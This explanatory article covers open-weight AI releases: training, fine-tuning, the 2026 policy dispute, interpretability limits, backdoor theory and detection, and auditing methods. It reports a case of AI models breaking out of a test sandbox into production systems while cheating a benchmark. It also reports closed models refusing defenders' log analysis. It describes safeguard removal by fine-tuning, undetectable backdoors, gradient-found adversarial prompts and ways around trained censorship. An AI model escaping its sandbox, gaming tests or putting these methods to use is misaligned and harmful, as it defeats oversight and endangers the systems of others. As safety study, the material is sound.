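# Releasing AI model weights: effects on outside safety review, the variety of fine-tuned models and the concentration of capability

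## What a developer publishes when it releases weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has put its weights on the internet for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, study and alter the model without asking the developer, who usually won't find out. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released models this way. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT series, stay on their developers' servers. Outsiders can use these closed models only through a chat page or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests.

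*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer cannot undo a release, because people can copy and pass on published weights indefinitely. This is much of the reason governments and companies argue about releases. They also disagree about how a release affects outside safety checks, the variety of models that people build, and the number of organisations that hold the most capable systems.

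### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. Programmers write the layout of these steps, called the architecture, as ordinary code. The weights, also called parameters, are the values the code uses in the multiplications.

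Nobody picks the values by hand. Training begins with random weights. The developer's computers run a passage of text through the network, look up the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and turn that probability into a penalty, the loss, which is usually its negative logarithm. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. For each weight w the computers then work out how steeply the loss L changes as w changes, and move w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

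new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Over trillions of tokens, these steps produce a network that predicts text well. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on answers that people or other models have scored. They also use this training to teach the model to refuse some requests, and that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

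Running a finished model uses the same arithmetic as training to predict the next token. The computer reads the text so far, calculates the probability of each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Because this doesn't change the weights, somebody else needs only a copy of them and the code for the architecture to run the model.

Most developers publish their models on the website Hugging Face. The page there for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, holds the model's files, a licence, a description and a few lines of Python that download the model and start it. The files can be very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as TechNews reported in *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per parameter.

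Fine-tuning continues a model's training from the published weights instead of starting from random values. It needs far less data and computing than the original run, and it produces a new set of weights. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who trains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes like Sondheim. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. BadLlama, a derivative of Meta's Llama, has lost all of the original's safeguards, and Nobel and colleagues put the cost of such a removal at under $200. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but with restrictions. When Nobel and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's customers had to upload their data to OpenAI's servers and accept limits on what they could train the model to do.

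Safeguards outside the weights are not included in the download. A developer that keeps its weights private can filter requests, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts, because every request passes through its servers. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home or in a company data centre can leave out all of these safeguards. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, noted that a hospital or bank can use a model locally without sharing confidential data with the developer, which also makes the developer less able to notice misuse.

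### From interface to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. The present dispute mostly concerns the step from an API to downloadable weights. The next step, releasing the training data and training code as well, gets less attention. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of the builders of the fully open OLMo models, reserves the term "open source" for models released with weights, data and code. Lambert's examples include OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight only, and Nvidia's Nemotron models sit in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data.

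In ordinary speech people call all of these "open source", which in software has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the software definition, set out to fix a meaning for AI as well. It began a public consultation in 2022 and released the first version of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) recount. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Those freedoms mean little without the materials that a person would want when making changes, so the Initiative also lists what a developer must supply:

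- the parameters, on terms that the Initiative has approved;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item requires a developer to describe all the training data, but not necessarily to publish it. The developer must explain where the data came from, how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and where others can get whatever is obtainable, including for a fee. It may withhold data that it cannot share. A model can therefore meet the definition without being fully open in the sense of having published its data.

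Even so, hardly any prominent model qualifies. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none includes the data recipe. Approved licences are more common. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative counted them on half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report, but added that an approved licence does not by itself make a model open source. Fully open models do exist, and not all are small research projects. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

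How much the missing pieces matter depends on the user's goal. Weights are enough to adapt a model to a task, but Nobel and colleagues argue that they are not enough to build a successor. They say no engineer outside Meta could have got from Llama 2 to Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data. This seems a little too strong, since a rival with enough chips and data of its own can build a better model without Meta's help, and several have. But without the original data and code, nobody can repeat the training run with one thing changed, which is how a scientist would find out why a model behaves as it does.

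### Releases from 2023 to 2026

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters. Meta released Llama 2 that July, the French company Mistral released its first model in September, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, followed in July 2024. From 2025 the list is almost entirely Chinese, and its only American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025. DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out by July. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. The best of these models trail the best closed models by several months.

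The two latest releases went in stages, so the developers could still change their minds, but only until they published the weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own interface, then released the weights by July 27, as promised. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held the weights back. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to Z.ai, the model had become better at finding security holes than planned, and the company wanted to harden it first. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such holes, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the weights on August 28, two weeks after presenting the model.

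### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports spread that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter warning against "premature restrictions". By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it.

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that a start-up, a university or a public institution can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among model developers, and among cloud, chip and software companies, because many organisations can adapt and deploy the same models. They also argue that customers keep control of their data and any improvements they make, and that no single supplier can lock them in.

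The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if there are only a handful of closed systems, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, they say, a broad community can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that people defending computer systems against attackers who use advanced AI need comparable models.

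An incident that month partly supports the last point. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. This is a single case, though, and the obstacle was a refusal policy, which a closed developer could relax for defenders it trusts.

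Axios notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue from access to closed models. These financial interests do not predict every company's position, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter and Anthropic did not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". But he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon,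 while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Alignment risks are those of a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. He adds that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

The two sides' stated positions are fairly close. Both favour rigorous evaluation, and neither wants a ban. They disagree about when evidence of harm is needed. The letter asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei asks for tests in advance. This difference might be tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw it once a harm appears. Compromise is harder with released weights, which the developer can't withdraw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*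 (2026) adds a reason to judge each model separately: some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are open, and others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights stay closed.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West take a third position, rejecting the economic argument that Amodei largely grants. In "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters" (*Nature*, 2024), they argued that openness leaves power in AI roughly where it was, because a few large companies still own the computing, the data and the channels to customers. Whittaker, who is president of the messaging service Signal, restates the case in *Open Source* (2026). She grants that open models are useful, and Signal itself runs a small one on users' phones to blur faces in photographs. But she argues that even an open model needs huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure,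 and that releasing it does nothing about economies of scale, the reach of established companies or the power to set tools and standards. In her view, software earned a reputation for spreading power, and the word "open" has carried that reputation over to AI, which has not earned it.

This objection also applies to the most open models, so publishing more than the weights would not answer it. Whittaker differs here from James Landay, another critic of the letter, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), Landay agrees with the instinct behind the letter but calls weights without data and code "open distribution", because they let people run a model without ensuring that they can trust it or build the next one. Landay's remedy is full openness, with universities building leading systems themselves, though Whittaker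 would presumably ask who would pay for the computers.

These claims raise three questions. Do outsiders who have the weights find safety problems they could not have found through an interface, and can anyone then fix the copies already in circulation? Do the people who fine-tune released models produce real variety, or many near-copies of a few originals with the same faults? Does release spread frontier capability more widely, or do chips, data and distribution keep it with the companies and states that already had it?

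## Why weights cannot be inspected like source code

The hope that outsiders will make released models safer comes largely from open-source software, where having many people read the code is said to make bugs easy to find. Nobel and colleagues accept part of the comparison, since anyone can attack a released model and report what goes wrong. But after a software bug is reported, somebody still has to find the faulty line, work out why it is wrong, change it and rebuild the program. Each of these steps is harder with weights, and some are impossible for most models.

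### How public code gets fixed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free library with which many websites encrypted their traffic. The encryption protocol has a "heartbeat" feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. If an attacker sent four letters and gave the length as 500, the server returned the four letters and the next 496 characters in its memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. A single request could expose up to 64 kilobytes of memory, according to OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014).

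This bug has an exact location. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* places it at line 1462 of one file and line 2591 of another, where a comparison was missing. The repair amounts to one instruction:

if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 > length of the record received, discard the message

Here payload is the length the sender stated, and the other numbers are the bytes that the rest of the message takes up. A programmer who knows nothing else about OpenSSL can see that this code is correct, because the published standard for heartbeats requires a computer to ignore any message whose stated length is greater than what it contains. OpenSSL released the corrected version on April 7, 2014, six days after a Google engineer reported the bug.

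One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the code containing the Heartbleed bug in 2011 and missed the error. More than two years passed before two teams found it independently. OpenSSL was then receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Publishing the code allowed people to check it but didn't fund that work. AI may make such checks much cheaper. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, has launched an opt-in service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

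Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool, and in February 2024 added a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and that a memory-checking tool was giving odd errors (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund, 2024). Someone who only read the public source would probably have missed the backdoor, because most of it was disguised as compressed test files in the repository, and the line that unpacked them was only in the release archives.

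After noticing a symptom, Freund could trace it with ordinary tools. Freund recorded the processor's path with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the two paths diverged, and saw that the backdoor had redirected a function used to check login keys. Linux distributors reverted to an earlier version within hours. Public code did not prevent the attack, and luck played a part in its discovery, but investigators could trace the backdoor to a specific file and function.

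### What goes wrong with weights

A fault in a model can't be located by line number, as a fault in source code can. In source code, a name such as "payload" has a meaning that the programmer chose, and the language's manual defines what a comparison does. A weight is only a multiplier between two steps of a calculation, and its effect depends on the weights around it. In the simplest common kind of network, each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Doubling everything that feeds into one of these neurons and halving every weight leading out of it would not change the network's answers. Neither would swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections. Two files can therefore differ in nearly every number and still hold the same model.

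Nor does each neuron have one job. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an early image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe as a shortage of space: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own. Each concept is a direction instead, meaning a pattern across many neurons. If x is the list of outputs from a layer of n neurons for some input (their activations), then

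x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, with m much larger than n

where dᵢ is the direction for concept i, and fᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. This can work because only a few concepts are present at a time, and because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. For a reviewer it is bad news. Switching off one neuron disturbs many concepts slightly, and removing one concept means changing many neurons.

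Even if a reviewer finds the weights behind a bad answer, it is hard to say in what sense they are wrong. The heartbeat code broke a written rule, but no document specifies what any particular weight should be. Training gave it a value that lowered the loss, and the same weight may contribute to thousands of good answers. The cause of the fault may also lie outside the file. Nobel and colleagues mention chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which might come from Nigerian English in the training text. Without the training data, outsiders can only make an educated guess.

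Changing a model's weights is easy, but predicting the effect is hard. Intel and AMD regularly submit changes to Linux so that it works well with their chips, and the maintainers can read each change before accepting it. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models cannot have an equivalent process because nobody can confidently predict how a proposed change would affect the model's behaviour. This slightly overstates the difference, since people can test an altered model, and programmers also rely on tests. But a maintainer can usually see which parts of a program a patch affects, while a fine-tune can change every weight at once, and tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try.

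### The comparison with compiled programs

A fairer comparison might be with compiled software. A compiler turns source code into machine code, a long string of numbers that few people can read directly. Companies sell most commercial programs in that form, but security analysts still examine them using decompilers, which turn machine code back into something close to source code. Researchers have long hoped to do the same for neural networks. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that likens their work to reverse engineering "complicated binaries into human-readable source code".

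Decompilers work because machine code keeps much of the programmer's structure. The processor's manual defines every instruction, and the compiler translates a program piece by piece, so functions, loops and comparisons leave recognisable traces. Even without the original names and comments, an analyst reading a decompiled copy of OpenSSL could still see the server copying memory without first checking the length.

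As with a compiled program, each operation in a neural network is fully understood, but a neural network has no original source code for a decompiler to recover. No programmer wrote the rules the model follows, and training did not translate them from anything else. The training data is the closest thing to a source, but it is a collection of text, not a description of how to process text, and the weights retain only part of it. Nobel and colleagues compare the problem to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake.

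Weights are easier to study than machine code in some ways. The xz backdoor appeared to check for certain debugging tools, and it stayed inactive under some conditions, which made it harder to analyse. Recording a neural network's activations doesn't change its arithmetic, so the network can't detect the recording. A researcher with the weights can also repeat a calculation exactly, alter one internal number, and see what happens to the answer, and interpretability research depends on such experiments.

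### What interpretability research can recover

One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It converts each activation x into a much longer list f, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. A typical version is trained to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the error in rebuilding x, the second penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If training goes well, many entries stand for something a person can name. Researchers find the name by looking at the passages of text that make an entry large.

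Autoencoders rebuild a model's activations imperfectly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, on its test prompts, such autoencoders failed to reproduce 6% of the variation in activations at the model's first layer and 53% at layer 22. The explanations are also long. For each example, between about 10,700 and 31,100 entries differed between the original prompt and an altered version, and so could have played some part in the answer.

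Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how a model's parts work together. Lindsey and colleagues built a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that replaced the neurons in some of its components with 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret. They traced how these features affected one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this in the real model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

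That is good evidence for one step of reasoning on one question. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Where the replacement model differs from the real one, they add a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them.

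Anthropic did this work on its own model, Claude, whose weights are private. Outsiders can do similar work on models with public weights. *ADAG* (2026) automates the descriptions of such traces and applies the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released code for a tool that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers, along with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

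Natural language autoencoders, another method from 2026, describe a model's activations in ordinary English. One adapted copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from it. The descriptions are easy to read, but one could contain enough to identify an activation without correctly explaining why the model acted as it did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

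Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field has been too pessimistic. In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the neurons in that early image network were muddled mostly because of flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools, rather than because of superposition. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata adds that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to testingthewaters's summary of one of Goodfire's supporting results, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

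If this holds up, reading a model will be much more practical than most researchers assumed, and people with the weights will benefit most. But average loss is a poor guide to safety, because a backdoor that responds to one input in a billion barely affects it. An account of the model could leave out the backdoor and still look nearly complete. Reviewers who know what a neuron responds to also still have to judge whether the model should behave that way.

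Two of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to work that should help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. Both teams still look inside models, but they are looking for particular problems and can miss those nobody thought to look for.

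### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

There is a more basic limit on finding deliberate faults. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The classifier does well in every test, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application. The researchers examine whether the bank could detect this.

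Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, and the difference between them is important for open weights.

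The black-box theorem applies to a bank that can only send inputs to a classifier and see its outputs. Like almost all modern cryptography, the theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. On that assumption, every method of training a classifier has a backdoored counterpart, and however many applications the bank tries, it will not find one on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagree. Seeing some applications altered to trigger the backdoor would not help the bank make new ones.

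This is a strong argument against relying on an interface alone. But the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it there. A bank with the weights might notice something odd, although it still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box theorem gives the bank all the weights and all the training data, and the backdoor remains undetectable. The price is that the theorem covers only a narrow class of models, networks with one hidden layer of the form

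h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The developer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Any efficient method of finding the backdoor would also solve those problems. Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems of the same family. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer networks built from the simple neurons described earlier. That proof assumes it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

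Large language models differ from this construction because their developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in Llama or Kimi, but it does rule out a general promise that an expert with the weights and enough time will find whatever is there. To make that promise about language models, a reviewer would need an argument based on how they differ from the models in the theorem, and nobody has yet supplied one.

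### Removing and finding backdoors

A user might be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. In one method that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, the user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the answers. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then get nearly the same answer, so a tiny secret change has little effect. This works on any classifier, however malicious its maker, and doesn't require understanding the weights. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and the user has to know roughly how large the secret changes might be. The guarantee fails if an attacker can make larger changes without anyone noticing. It is also unclear how to apply the method to a chatbot, where changing one word can legitimately change the answer.

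Further training, which seems a more natural remedy, is not guaranteed to work either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can have a counterpart of similar size that gives identical outputs but does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that defenders can learn to recognise the triggers for a common type of backdoor, which an attacker plants by corrupting the labels on some of the training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the triggers. If the rule for identifying triggers is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the attacker's model to learn, and the backdoor does not work.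 In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

The result does not contradict the earlier theorems, because Goldwasser and colleagues considered an attacker who controls more of the training than just the labels, as a dishonest developer does. Kaneko's proof also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and already has examples of the trigger, which are often the hardest part to get. The proof applies best when someone else has tampered with an honest developer's data and an incident has since revealed some triggers.

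*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor before anyone has seen it operate. The method calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. In two small language models, it ranked part of the trigger phrase first out of the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but it failed in all 16 cases where attackers had adapted to it.

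Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model to look for backdoors in fine-tuned models. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and wrote a one-page summary of the words most affected. The language model was given this summary and a note on what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, and correctly described the hidden change in all 40. However, Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short rule-based script given the same summary. The language model also found more backdoors when it was given the output of a test that runs the inspected model and takes little compute.

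Bulut's method found none of the backdoors in low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train while leaving the original ones fixed. *LoRAScan* (2026) works on adapters, but it checks inputs as they arrive instead of inspecting the weights in advance. Tested on 12,475 backdoor inputs and the same number of clean ones, it rejected 98.5% of the backdoor inputs and let through 96.6% of the clean ones. This could protect a company already using the adapter, as long as the company keeps the filter running.

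These results are encouraging for ordinary attacks on small models. But Khilar's two models have roughly 360 million parameters each, and Kimi K3 is nearly 8,000 times as large. Bulut's comparison also needs a trusted original, so it can show what a fine-tuner added to Gemma but not what Google might have put there originally.

### Checking a model by rebuilding it

Software has another safeguard, which works even if nobody understands the finished program. If a developer publishes the source code and the exact build instructions, anyone can compile the program and compare the result with the official download. If the build is carefully arranged, the two files match bit for bit, so even one changed byte is detectable. A similar comparison of xz's release archives with its repository would have revealed the extra line, but someone would still have had to recognise it as suspicious, because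 release archives often contain files that the repository lacks.

Outsiders cannot check most open-weight models by rebuilding them, because they do not have the training data and code. Someone who downloads the weights can confirm that their copy matches the file the developer posted, but not that the developer trained the model as claimed.

Fully open models come closer to source code in what outsiders can inspect. Lambert counts Olmo 3, a reasoning model released in November 2025, as fully open, and Apertus, from a Swiss public consortium, is another example. Outsiders can search these models' training data for suspicious or poisoned text and for the origin of odd behavior. They can also test a suspected cause by retraining the model without that data. This gives them a good part of what they would have with source code, although the weights themselves are no easier to read.

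Model weights are hard to rebuild exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, but to 1 if it subtracts 100,000,000 before adding 1. A large training run divides its sums among many chips, whose timing can vary and change the order of addition, and each small difference affects all the later steps. Unless the developer has forced every operation into a fixed order, a second run with the same data and code will produce different weights. The two models may behave much alike, but that does not rule out a backdoor in one of them, because backdoors are designed to escape ordinary tests.

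The other obstacle is computing power, since repeating a whole training run takes about as much as the original. A developer can make a smaller check possible by publishing copies of the weights from several points during training. Outsiders could then repeat the training between two of these copies and see whether they end up close to the second. They would have to allow for rounding differences, though, and a larger allowance leaves more room for tampering.

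Even a perfect match would leave a gap that software builds don't normally have. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues involve tampering only with the random numbers at the start of training. A dishonest developer could publish the real data and code, run them exactly as described, and still deliver a backdoored model. To rule this out, someone else has to supply the random numbers, or the developer has to prove that it drew them fairly. Either has to happen before training starts, so nobody can add this check to a model that is already public.

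## What outside reviewers can do with weights that an interface does not allow

Reviewers can use a model's weights without understanding them. With the weights on their own machines, they can read and change the model's internal values as it answers, calculate which inputs would push it towards a bad answer, or train it further and test the result. An ordinary chat page allows none of this. Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether reviewers with this access find more faults.

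### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort the access that a reviewer might have as follows.

| Level | What the reviewer gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks, automated searches for bad prompts |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by that information |
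| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights | Gradients, reading and changing activations, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Has the weights | All of the above, on a copy the reviewer keeps |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its origin, designing better-aimed tests |

Some commercial interfaces offer a little more than black-box access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, lists GPT-5 as a model that users can fine-tune without having the weights.

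Publishing weights gives everyone white-box access, but most open-weight developers offer little outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues object that black-box reviewers cannot study a model separately from the filters on its inputs and outputs. A reviewer with the weights can test the model without those filters, but learns nothing about the filters that a particular company runs.

### Attacks that use gradients

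In training, computers work out how the loss changes as each weight changes. A reviewer can keep the weights fixed and calculate how the loss changes as the input changes. For a model that labels images, a simple attack starts from an image x and computes

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

where L is the loss for the correct label and ε is a change too small for people to notice. Every value in the image moves slightly in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Even if an interface reported exact probabilities, an outsider would have to alter each value separately and query the model again to estimate the same slopes. With the weights, one calculation gives all of them, at a few times the cost of a single query.

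Text is harder to attack this way because a prompt cannot contain a word that is 1% of the way to another word. Attackers instead use the gradient to pick promising substitutions and then try them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that human testers and black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written with human help are among the most effective attacks.

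Weights also let a reviewer attack a model's activations directly. The reviewer looks for a change to these internal numbers that has the same effect as the secret phrase that sets off a backdoor, which can be much easier than finding the phrase itself. Perhaps no real prompt would produce the altered numbers, so a model can fail this test without being dangerous, but passing it is more reassuring than passing a test with ordinary prompts.

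### Reading and changing activations

The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations x from one layer and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here p might be the probability that the model's answer is false. The reviewer sets w and b using examples for which the truth is known. Casper and colleagues imagine a reviewer who worries that a chatbot will tell conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. By asking questions, the reviewer can only find out whether it does so in the cases tested. If the reviewer's probes cannot identify from the activations which kind of user the chatbot is talking to, that is better evidence that it won't do so in untested cases, though not proof, because a more complicated probe might succeed.

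Steering changes the activations. The reviewer averages a model's activations over honest answers and over dishonest ones, subtracts the dishonest average from the honest one to get a direction v, and adds a multiple of v while the model is answering:

x′ = x + αv

If the answer changes, the reviewer has something to follow up.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on dishonesty that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give correct ones, so the models contain the knowledge. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

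Showing the models truthful answers to other questions first worked well, and anyone can do that through an interface. Fine-tuning them on honest answers about unrelated topics also worked well. Another successful method was to omit the chat format. A chat service adds markers to the text to show whose turn it is, and developers probably train censorship mainly into replies that follow those markers. Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen3 a made-up report, without these markers, that criticised a censored AI's answer and broke off just as an "Unbiased AI" was about to reply. The model's continuation contained many of the facts that its normal answers left out.

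Steering was not among the most reliable methods. Asking the model whether its own answer was true detected falsehoods about as well as a probe did, though the probe took less compute to run. None of the methods eliminated all the false answers.

### Fine-tuning as a test

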